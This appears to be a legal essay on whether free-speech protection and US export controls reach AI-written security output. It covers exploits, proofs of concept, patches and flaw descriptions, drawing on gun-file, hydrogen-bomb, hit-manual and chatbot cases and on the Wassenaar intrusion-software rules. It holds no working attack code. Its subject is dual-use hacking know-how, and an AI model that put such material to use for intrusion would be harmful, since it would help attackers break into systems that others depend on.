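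Defense Distributed argued more broadly that its files were information and that the Supreme Court treats sharing information as speech. The judges answered that the precedents it cited had depended on the purpose of the law or of the disclosure. They thought gun files were more like aeronautical charts. Courts have treated these charts as products, like a compass, even though they convey information, because users rely on them without weighing the information. The reasoning is close to that of *Vartuli*.

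To tell expressive code from functional code, a court should examine:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how the writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- its purpose, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The opinion gives these factors no weights and doesn't explain what happens when they conflict.

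The sentence most relevant to exploit code is a brief remark that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware "are not per se unconstitutional", meaning that such a law isn't invalid merely because it restricts what programmers may share. The judges did not hold that every such law is valid, or that the First Amendment never covers malicious code. The case involved no viruses, so the remark doesn't bind later courts, though a government lawyer would certainly quote it.

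### A case lost on the pleadings

The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's case because its complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, did not contain enough facts to show whether the gun files are speech. The complaint listed many file formats without explaining what each file did or which ones the New Jersey law covered. Some were plain text files about federal gun statutes, which the law clearly does not cover. The complaint called the files an expression of "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but it did not explain what ideas they conveyed, or to whom. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether the files are speech or whether New Jersey had a good enough reason for its law.

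Everytown Law, a gun-control group that supported the state, overstates the result in the title *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. Another publisher could challenge the same law with a better complaint and might win.

The court did fully decide Defense Distributed's argument that the words "may be used" were too vague. The company had objected that a file one programmer can use is useless to another. The judges rejected this argument because the law depends on what the file can do, whatever other uses it has, and juries routinely decide such technical questions. A legislature drafting a similar law for exploits could presumably refer to code that "may be used" to break into a computer. But the judges also relied on the New Jersey law covering only digital models that can program a 3D printer, which excludes nearly all existing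 code. Exploits have no characteristic file format, so a law about them would be harder to limit in this way.

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear the case. They accept that the government may take a program's function into account, but they object to the Third Circuit considering it at the start of the analysis. Under *Junger*, a court first recognises source code as speech and then considers its function when deciding whether the restriction is justified. Under the Third Circuit's approach, if a publisher's code fails the initial test, the government never has to justify the restriction.

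They argue that this is the wrong order because the Supreme Court treats even incitement and threats as speech before asking whether the government may punish them. The Court has also extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games without requiring proof that a particular work was expressive enough. And the new test requires a publisher to explain unfamiliar technology in detail before the case has produced any evidence. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the test's five factors and denied a company temporary relief because its filings lacked the facts needed to apply them.

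The panel's strongest reply is that code runs nearly everything, so if all of it is speech, anyone who objects to a rule about the software in cars or kitchen appliances can demand that the government satisfy the First Amendment. Under *Junger*'s order the government does have to justify such a rule, but that may not be very hard. The government won in *Karn*, where the judge assumed that source code was speech, and the law survived in *Corley*, where the court held that DeCSS was speech.

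*Corley* fits the petitioners' position better than the panel's. The Second Circuit held that instructions a person can understand are speech even if the writer meant them for a computer. It also rejected the criticism from Kerr that the Third Circuit later accepted. *Vartuli* gives the panel some support, because in that case the software's intended use determined whether it was speech.

The petition is weaker on the facts of its own case. The petitioners ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code", but the panel objected that the company had not shown that its files communicate. *Junger* concerned ordinary source code, while the panel noted that 3D design files may not be clearly either source or object code. The petitioners stress that their files "do not self-execute" and that making a gun takes further software, equipment, materials and human judgment. That argument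 may help a publisher of gun designs, but it would do little for the author of a compiled exploit, which runs as soon as someone starts it.

New Jersey first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, according to the Supreme Court's docket. On 24 September the Court requested a response by 26 October. It later extended the deadline, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December the docket showed no decision on whether the Court would take the case. The Court's request for a response is weak evidence that at least one justice found the petition worth a closer look.

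The petition also asks the Court to decide whether the New Jersey court should have sent the case back to Texas. The justices could take up that question alone. If they ordered the case back, they might vacate the Third Circuit's judgment without deciding anything about code. If they refuse the case, *Junger* will continue to bind federal courts in Ohio, and the five factors will continue to bind those in New Jersey. Neither rule binds courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion on code in Bernstein's case.

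### The proof of concept, the exploit and the patch

Suppose New Jersey and Ohio each copied the gun law and made it a crime to distribute code that may be used to attack a computer. The engineer with the compression library wants to share the model's answer, so she challenges the law in both states. Whether the answer is speech before she shares it is a separate question.

In New Jersey, she has a good claim that the First Amendment covers her proof of concept if she wants to send it to the library's maintainer. She would be sending source code to another programmer to prove that a flaw exists, and the maintainer could learn from it how a damaged file makes the library crash. She would have to state these facts in her complaint. Defense Distributed failed to include comparable facts in its own. In Ohio, the First Amendment would cover the program simply because it is source code.

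The answers differ when nobody reads the code, for example if she sells the same program to someone who only wants to crash a competitor's servers, or if an AI agent downloads and runs it. A federal judge in New Jersey could find that this use expresses nothing and uphold the law without applying First Amendment scrutiny. A judge in Ohio would still apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would probably win there too, but it would need evidence that the harm is real and that the law reduces it.

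Under the New Jersey approach, the First Amendment might cover a file when it goes to one recipient but not another. This is awkward for AI developers because a model's output filter has to work without the evidence that both sides could present to a judge months later.

Compiled exploits do badly under the five factors because they are object code, their purpose is to run, and they communicate with a machine. The court's remark about viruses supports the same conclusion. Sending a compiled exploit to a security analyst for study might be an exception, since analysts take compiled programs apart to learn how they work, which arguably makes the use expressive. *Junger* offers the engineer little help because its reasoning depended on programmers reading source code. An Ohio judge could extend the rule to compiled programs or decline to.

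The engineer would have a better argument in New York. The Second Circuit presumes that the First Amendment covers even compiled code when one programmer sends it to another, so the state's restriction would have to survive intermediate scrutiny. Corley lost at that stage partly because he could suggest no narrower restriction. The engineer could suggest letting people send an exploit privately to whoever maintains the software, and letting them publish it once most users have installed the patch. A law with neither exception would be harder to defend than the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows some research. Adding a few explanatory comments to the code would help her much less. They might show that the code communicates something, but the state could still regulate what it does, just as it could regulate a skeleton key with a slogan on it.

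The copied law wouldn't apply to the patch, which cannot attack anything. A state that wanted to restrict patches because attackers study them would need another law. In Ohio, the First Amendment would cover the patch's source code under *Junger*. In New Jersey, the answer would depend on how the patch is distributed. If the engineer sends the maintainer a few changed lines to review, her case is much like the one for the proof of concept. But many users receive a patch as a compiled update that installs itself, and almost nobody reads it. Under the five factors, which test whether code expresses something but not whether it does harm, that update is nearly as functional as the exploit. The most plainly beneficial of the three programs could therefore fall outside the First Amendment.

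A state would struggle to use this gap. To justify holding back a patch, it would argue that skilled readers can work out the flaw from it, and so would concede that the patch communicates something. It would also lose the argument that defeated Corley, that the law regulated only what the code makes a computer do.

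## Court rulings on dangerous information in plain words

The model's description of the flaw in the compression library is ordinary prose. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Volokh wrote that descriptions of an algorithm in human language "are dangerous precisely because they communicate to humans". A ban on such a description is therefore a ban on telling people something. American judges rarely accept such bans, but they have ruled against the publisher of an article on the hydrogen bomb and the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

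### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate science courses, spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He visited weapons plants and interviewed staff with the Energy Department's permission, but had no access to classified documents. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, asked the department to check the technical details in his article. Officials replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

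The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, and officials don't have to classify it first. The Act forbids anyone to disclose the data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

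Government lawyers conceded that some of Morland's material was public, but argued that the government could still restrict public facts if putting them together would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine's experts disputed how much Morland had added. In an affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they argued that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could reach the same concept from public documents and ordinary reasoning. By their count, the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript.

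Judge Robert Warren sided with the government on 26 March. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) found that some of the article's key concepts were not public and that nobody had published a correct description of the American design. He gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts mattered, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren mentioned G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few of its readers could have done.

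Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one in a basement. He ruled against the magazine because a court could later correct that ruling if it was mistaken, whereas a mistaken ruling for the magazine might contribute to a nuclear war. He said the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Those papers described past events, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them. But Warren added that he would have stopped Morland's article even without the statute.

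His finding of "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm is hard to reconcile with the evidence. The government claimed only that publication would raise the risk of more countries getting the bomb, or getting it earlier. If that risk, with no country named, counts as immediate harm, the test is much looser than its wording suggests.

The magazine soon had new evidence. A researcher had found two government reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where a declassification mistake had left them for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still kept the ban in place. Warren ruled that an official mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, although he couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read them. Recent press articles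 didn't change his mind either, because they only speculated about the design.

Chuck Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out a cruder design from public sources without seeing Morland's article. A Wisconsin newspaper printed his letter about it in September. The government then abandoned its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, so Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges.

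The lawsuit itself may have helped reveal the secret. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's affidavits had effectively confirmed that Morland's design was right, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. An official order against a description of a software flaw would likewise confirm to attackers that the flaw was real.

### When a model puts the facts together

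A model that reviews the compression library does something similar to what Morland did, because it uses public code to identify a flaw that nobody has noticed. On Warren's reasoning, its description of the flaw can be new and restrictable even though the code is public. Export rules also raise the question of whether a description drawn from public material can be restricted.

But Warren's reasoning also depended on Morland's skill being scarce. Anyone with an account can ask the same model to review the same software library, and may well get the same answer. If so, an order silencing one user achieves little. Warren might not have accepted this argument, since he refused to treat the Los Alamos reports as public even though visitors could have read them. He wanted proof that the ban had become useless, which the magazine couldn't supply. A user who could show that several models readily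 find the same flaw would have better evidence than the magazine did.

The government would face two further problems. The first is that no American statute makes software flaws secret from the moment someone finds them. Warren thought he could do without a statute, but his case concerned the hydrogen bomb. The second is that the harm from a flaw is usually repairable, because the maintainer can issue a patch and owners can restore their machines. A flaw in software that runs hospitals or power stations would be a harder case, since people might die before the patch arrived. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered whether the government could classify AI research as it does nuclear research, and found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of speculative risks, even risks to human survival.

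The ban kept Morland's article out of print for about six months, far longer than the few weeks that defenders may need. But Judge Warren took seventeen days to get from an emergency order to a considered ruling on one article, which the magazine itself had given to officials. No court could do that for every answer a model gives. To control outputs this way, the government would need a standing rule that a filter could apply, and judges would have to approve the rule without knowing which descriptions it would block.

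### A manual for contract killers

Courts can also hold publishers responsible after publication. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people, including a disabled child whose father had hired him. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, published by Paladin Press, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of its legal argument, Paladin conceded that it had meant the book to train professional killers, but it claimed that the First Amendment still protected the publisher. The trial judge agreed.

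In 1997 the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision and let the lawsuit proceed. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints the main passages of the opinion. The Supreme Court had held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that people may advocate lawbreaking in the abstract, but the Fourth Circuit judges thought step-by-step instructions were different. *Hit Man* was so detailed, they wrote, that it was as if the instructor were standing beside the killer. They also thought a jury could find that the book had no use except to teach murder.

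The judges limited their ruling to publishers who intend to help criminals. They said the First Amendment doesn't protect such a publisher, even one who sells to everybody, but may protect one who merely knows, or could foresee, that somebody might misuse the information. *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES* (Frissell, 1997), a mailing-list post, quotes their reasoning that the book's advertising and narrow subject "effectively targeted" it at criminals. Film-makers and broadcasters had warned that they would face a lawsuit whenever a viewer copied a crime. The judges replied that Perry, unlike a copycat who misuses a film, had used the book exactly as Paladin intended.

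The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, so the ruling stood. But the book could still be found, and Volokh later told a Harvard audience that a Google search turned up about eight copies, according to the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*.

The engineer would face little legal risk under this ruling if she published the description to warn the library's users, even if an attacker misused it. She would face much more if she posted it on a criminal forum with a list of companies that hadn't installed the patch. The company that runs the model presumably knows that some customers are criminals, but the Fourth Circuit required more than this general knowledge. A company that advertised its model as a tool for breaking into businesses would look much more like Paladin.

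### Intent, detail and audience

*Hit Man* was an easy case because Paladin had conceded its intent and the book had no obvious lawful use. Most security research has both lawful and criminal uses. Volokh's article covers such research as part of a wider category he calls crime-facilitating speech, which makes it easier for people to commit crimes or do other harm. His examples include reports of security flaws in an operating system and explanations of how viruses work. Volokh (2004) noted when he released an early version that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided how far the First Amendment protects such speech.

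Intent mattered in the case of a man named McDanel, who was convicted under the main federal hacking law for communicating information about a security flaw. According to Volokh, the government said on appeal that such a disclosure could break the law only if the speaker meant to help people breach security, and would be lawful if he meant to press the software's producer to fix the flaw. Prosecutors conceded that they hadn't proved criminal intent and asked the court to reverse the conviction. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage researchers. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the group SnoSoft with liability over a published security bug, then withdrew the threat.

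The McDanel case shows why Volokh worries about tests based on purpose. A researcher angry at a slow company and a criminal angry at the same company might post identical reports, and a jury would have to guess which one meant harm. The amount of detail in a report is some evidence of intent, but it is ambiguous because the maintainer and an attacker need the same details.

Volokh puts more weight on who receives the information. A published report reaches system administrators, researchers and customers deciding whether to trust a product, and a ban would deprive all of them of it. Someone who privately explains the flaw to a person planning to break into a company's network informs nobody else. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading*, Volokh concludes that the law may punish speech to a few people when the speaker knows they will probably use it for crime. He would also allow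 restrictions on facts with almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords, and on information that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack. The description of the library's flaw fits neither exception.

Federal law on bomb-making instructions already makes a similar distinction. It punishes people who distribute instructions intending that someone use them for a violent federal crime. Separately, it punishes people who give them to a particular person knowing that person plans such a crime. Volokh's blog post *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* described the second offence as essentially about help given to an individual.

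A model's answer doesn't fit neatly into this distinction. It goes to one person, like private help, but the AI company offers the same service to millions of strangers and usually knows little about any of them. The case for liability is strongest when a user tells the model that he plans to break into a named company, and the model then explains the flaw he needs. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the AI company knows what a user typed if no employee has read it.

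The government might also argue that an answer like this is part of the crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* describes how the Supreme Court has revived an old First Amendment exception under that name since 2006. The exception has always been poorly defined. It would apply more readily to help with a planned break-in than to a public warning about a flaw.

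### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Morland and Paladin plainly had speech rights, and the dispute was over how far those rights went. It isn't obvious that a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, faced that question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot modelled on a television character. His mother sued Google and the company that ran the chatbot, and the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

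Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", so she could still have ruled that it was speech once she had more evidence. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive information. The product-defect claims could proceed only where they concerned the app's design, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas it expressed.

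The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wrote that the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He thought the judge should have asked who was speaking, and that the company had made this harder by apparently relying on its users' right to listen instead of its own right to publish. This let the company avoid calling itself a publisher, a label that could have hurt it in a defamation suit. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling.

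FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no automatic right to appeal immediately. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's position. A government lawyer could cite her order in a dispute over flaw descriptions, but it would be weak support because it is one trial judge's provisional statement in a private lawsuit over a companion chatbot. The case involved no government ban.

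In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model has no constitutional rights, so its output can't be its own protected speech. He says the output isn't the developer's speech either, because the developer built a system that can produce almost any answer and never thought of the particular one it gave. It also isn't the speech of the user who asked the question, just as another person's answer wouldn't be. Salib would still give outputs some protection because they help people speak and learn, but he would let the government regulate them under a less demanding test than the one for speech itself.

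Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They agree that a model has no rights of its own, but they think its developer may have some and its users have important rights to receive information and to use a tool to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had rights.

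Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect outputs as human speech amplified by a tool. They compare a person using a model to a company or union spending money to spread its message. They are less sure about the right to listen, because they think speech requires a person who intends to communicate something. The crash of a falling tree, they note, isn't speech just because someone hears it. They acknowledge that a user controls a model less closely than a painter controls a brush, but doubt that she would lose her protection because the results are unpredictable.

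Their comparison works well for someone who asks a model to turn her opinions into an essay, but badly for the engineer. She asked whether the library had a flaw because she didn't know, so she had no message for the model to amplify. If the First Amendment protects the answer when it first reaches her, her right to receive information is a better reason.

Even if the First Amendment protects what an AI writes, the government can sometimes justify restricting it. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat a filter for weapons instructions as a content-based rule, which must pass strict scrutiny. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But that law covered only help given to or coordinated with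 listed groups, and people could still speak independently in their favour. A rule that kept every description of a software flaw from every user would restrict much more speech. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to plan for strong First Amendment protection, which seems prudent while the question is open.

### Asking, receiving and republishing

The disagreement matters most for the model's answer to the engineer. Her request is her own speech, and asking for a security review is not a crime. If she later posts the model's description online to warn other users, that is her speech too. Salib's argument doesn't change this, because the engineer has read the answer, chosen to repeat it and taken responsibility for it. Someone who repeats a fact from an encyclopaedia is likewise speaking, no matter who wrote the entry.

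The theories disagree about whether the government may stop the answer from reaching her. On Salib's view, it could order the company to block flaw descriptions and defend the order under a fairly lenient test. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's view would make the same order a content-based restriction subject to strict scrutiny, which it would probably fail if it also kept the description from the library's maintainer.

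Once she has the answer, the government's position is much weaker on either view. To stop her from posting it, officials would need to show something like the harm Warren found in the bomb article. To punish her afterwards, they would probably need to prove she meant to help attackers or knew she was helping a particular one. A government that wants to control descriptions therefore has a legal reason to act on the developer before any user reads them.

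Suppose she tells an AI agent to search a thousand libraries and publish whatever flaws it finds, and she never reads the results. Mark and Scher would probably still count the posts as hers, since she set out to publish security warnings and used a tool to do it. Salib's argument is stronger here than when she reads the answer first, because nobody would have read or endorsed the descriptions before they were published. Readers would have the same right to receive them as if she had written every word.

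## Export controls on hacking tools

Since March 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send certain hacking tools from the United States to certain buyers. This is the existing American control that comes closest to covering AI-written exploits, though its drafters wrote it for another purpose. The control began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 of them in 2015) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The members change the lists only by consensus, at a meeting each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own rules.

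In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools connected with "intrusion software" to their export control list. According to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), they were targeting surveillance products known as spyware or "state trojans". A police force or intelligence agency plants such a program on someone's phone or computer to watch what they do.

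### What is on the list

Under the EAR, software is intrusion software if it meets two conditions. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections against hostile code. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. An exploit that takes over a machine will often meet both conditions.

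But the definition is not itself an entry on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added or extended five entries that use the term, directly or through one another:

- 4A005: hardware "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software
- 4D004: software that does the same
- 4D001.a: software for developing or producing the items in 4A005 and 4D004
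- 4E001.a: technology for developing, producing or using those items
- 4E001.c: technology for developing intrusion software itself

No entry on the export control list covers intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that an unpublished exploit that a machine can run is not a listed item. If code on a victim's computer is intrusion software and also controls other intrusion software, BIS treats it as intrusion software, so it is not listed either.

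A spyware company may therefore need a licence to export the console that police use to infect and control phones, but not to export the exploit that breaks into each phone. Leaving exploits off the list makes more sense as a way to protect defenders' work than as a way to stop attacks. People who investigate break-ins constantly send one another samples of malicious code, an exchange that BIS calls vital. If exploits were on the list, a victim who took an infected laptop abroad might be exporting a controlled item.

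### The 2015 proposal

In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It did not normally do this before adopting Wassenaar changes, according to the law firm alert Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The draft would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS promised to review some applications favourably, such as those for most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and for the governments of Australia, Britain and New Zealand. It would presume refusal for any item that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that has no patch yet. It could also demand to see an applicant's source code.

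The draft covered much more than spyware. BIS wrote that the new software entries included penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. It also read "technology for the development of intrusion software" to include proprietary research on how to exploit computers. An American security firm would have had to apply for permission to send such research to its own engineers in Germany.

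The draft received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2022), many commenters thought the entries covered more than their drafters intended and described the technology badly. Many also objected to the number of licences that ordinary security work would need, and warned that the control on technology could "cripple" legitimate research. Privacy International wanted limits on the spyware trade, but it also thought the draft lacked clear protection for researchers.

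The objection about research was the hardest to meet by redrafting. To show that a flaw matters, a researcher often has to work out how someone would exploit it, and her notes are then a guide to developing an exploit, whatever she intends. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the common text instead of amending its own draft.

### The exemptions of 2017

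The members published three changes in December 2017. They changed loose wording about the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it to "command and control", which describes attack tools more closely. They exempted products that only deliver ordinary software updates, since an updater also puts new code on other people's machines. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which was the change that mattered most to researchers.

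The definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response both depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. Incident response means sharing information about an attack that has already happened with the people responsible for dealing with it or coordinating the response. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's examples of suitable recipients include system administrators, software developers, computer emergency teams and organisers of bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

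Two researchers who swap exploit techniques out of professional interest don't qualify, because neither is responsible for a repair. Commenters complained about this when BIS adopted the new text, but BIS kept the definitions and replied that much of what researchers share, such as attackers' tactics or the names of vulnerable products, is not on the list anyway. That is true of those examples but doesn't help a researcher who wants to share exploit details with a colleague. If she intends to publish her results, the work may qualify as fundamental research, which the EAR also don't cover.

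### License Exception ACE

The American rule appeared on 21 October 2021, almost eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. BIS postponed its start from January to 7 March 2022 and revised it that May. It came with License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export the listed items without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts recipients by country and by whether they belong to a government:

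| Recipient's country | Can ACE cover a private recipient? | Can ACE cover a government recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea | No | No |
| China, Russia and others in the groups that BIS labels D:1 and D:5 | Only a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or civilian health institution, or anyone for disclosure or incident response | Almost never |
| Countries in groups D:2 to D:4 only, such as Israel | Yes | Almost never |
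| Other countries | Yes | Yes |

"Government" here includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. One company warned BIS that its staff would have to look into a freelance bug hunter's connections before talking to him. BIS agreed that this would sometimes happen but kept the requirement, because a foreign government could otherwise get listed items through a contractor.

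ACE never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. After the interim rule came out, BIS noticed that a seller could avoid this condition by adding encryption to a tool, because hacking tools that include encryption usually stay under the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. The May 2022 revision added the same condition to the encryption exception.

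The disclosure exemption is broader for information than for tools. Technology shared to get a flaw fixed falls outside entries 4E001.a and 4E001.c, even if the recipient is a government agency in China. Exporting a listed tool to the same agency would require a licence, whatever the tool's purpose.

BIS expected the rule to add about 170 licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate but offered no other figure. Even if BIS was wrong by a factor of ten, the rule it adopted would be far less burdensome than the one it proposed in 2015.

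### Classifying the four outputs

Suppose the engineer who asked a model to review the compression library is in the United States and wants to send the results abroad privately. The EAR would generally stop applying to any results she published for everyone to download. ITAR takes precedence over the EAR, and BIS warns that military offensive exploits may count as defence articles under ITAR. Nothing suggests that her exploit was built for military use, so the EAR still apply.

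A compiled exploit that takes over a machine by making a library run outside instructions is intrusion software if it also gets past the machine's protections. The Commerce Control List does not include intrusion software, so the exploit falls under EAR99, the residual category for items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list. An exporter can usually send an EAR99 item without a licence unless the recipient or destination is under sanctions or there are signs of a forbidden use.

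The answer could change if the model had also written a program that delivers the exploit to a list of targets and controls the compromised machines, because entry 4D004 covers that kind of software.

The proof of concept only crashes the library. It takes no data and runs no outside instructions, so it probably isn't intrusion software. Even if the model had written an exploit that took control, that exploit would not be on the control list, either as source code or compiled. BIS says explicitly that a researcher does not need its permission to send exploit code privately to a foreign software vendor.

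The patch removes a flaw, so it is unrelated to generating or delivering an exploit. BIS also does not treat information about the discovery of a vulnerability as listed technology.

The plain-English description is harder to classify because its status depends on how much the model wrote. A paragraph that identifies the faulty function and the kind of file that triggers it is information about a vulnerability and needs no licence. A longer answer that explains step by step how to turn the crash into control of the machine looks like technology for developing intrusion software, under entry 4E001.c. She could still send that answer to the library's maintainer under the disclosure exemption. Under ACE, she could also send it to a private researcher in Germany who is merely curious, but she would need a licence to send it to a similar researcher in China.

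The export list therefore nearly reverses the order from the free speech cases. The compiled exploit has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection, but it is not on the list, so a government could not use the existing entries to control this dangerous file when an AI writes it. A written explanation of how to build the exploit has the strongest claim, and it is the only one of her four results that might need a licence.

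The drafters of the 2013 controls could reasonably treat expertise as the scarce part of hacking. A company that exported its methods might equip a foreign agency for years, while a single exploit would work only until it was patched. An AI model that writes exploits on request lets the recipient get one without learning how to write it.

The disclosure exemption is also hard to apply to a model's users. If the engineer worked in another country, the AI company would be the exporter when it sent her the detailed answer. She would probably qualify for the exemption if her employer relies on the library and she is responsible for its security, but the company sees only an account and a question. In most countries ACE would cover a private user anyway, so the problem is greatest in China and Russia, where the company would need to know her role, and wherever she might work for a government that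 ACE excludes.

### Could a model be a listed tool?

Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software, and a model that writes exploits does generate it, in the ordinary sense of "generate". If a model fell under that entry, BIS could require licences for some exports of it without adding anything to the list. The entry's heading was unchanged in a June 2026 copy on a third-party site, Base's *ECCN 4D004*.

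The EAR define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function described in the control list entry. The second excludes several kinds of parts and software, including software developed for general purposes.

The case for listing is strongest for a specialised model. A developer who trains a model on thousands of break-in exercises and rewards each success gives it properties that are responsible for generating exploits. The word "modified" could also cover an ordinary coding model that someone has trained further for attacks. The case is stronger still if the developer supplies the model with a program that launches the exploits it writes, because BIS says the penetration-testing tools on the list are those designed or modified to launch exploits or other malware.

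The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model. The skills that let it write an exploit also let it repair the flaw, explain the code to a student or build a website, so it is hard to call them peculiar to intrusion. BIS also says that a scanner that finds vulnerabilities without exploiting them is not on the list, and a model used only for security reviews resembles such a scanner.

It is also unclear whether weights are software. BIS numbered its short-lived entry for weights 4E091, and the E marks technology, while a D marks software. If weights are technology, 4D004 does not cover them, though it might cover a program built to run them. A regulator could then argue that the weights fall under 4E001.c, which has no "specially designed" condition, as technology for developing intrusion software. But technology means information necessary for an activity, and the weights may not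 meet that definition because people wrote exploits for decades without any model.

These entries probably don't cover an ordinary chatbot or coding model, but they probably do cover a model trained for attacks and sold together with software that launches them, at least as a package.

Listing a model would have a limited effect. Open-weight models would be exempt because their weights are published. The ACE license exception would let a developer send a closed model to private customers in most of the world. A customer who uses the model over the internet never receives it, and Rozenshtein doubts that such remote use is an export. BIS guidance supports that doubt: it told security professionals that running a penetration-testing program from an American server for an overseas client is not an export. The professional in that example runs the tool himself, so the guidance leaves open whether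 the same is true when the foreign client gives the instructions. It also doesn't cover the text or code that the model sends back, which does leave the country.

Listing the model could have a larger effect on the developer's own research. Entry 4E001.a covers unpublished technology for developing a listed tool, which might include the developer's methods for training the model. ACE allows companies to share this technology with most foreign employees in the United States, but not with nationals of embargoed countries or people acting for certain governments.

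### The Williams case

The best-known recent American prosecution over the sale of exploits, that of Peter Williams, did not use these entries or any other export control. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was an executive at Trenchant. Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits and other hacking tools for the United States and its closest allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that resells exploits to buyers including the Russian government.

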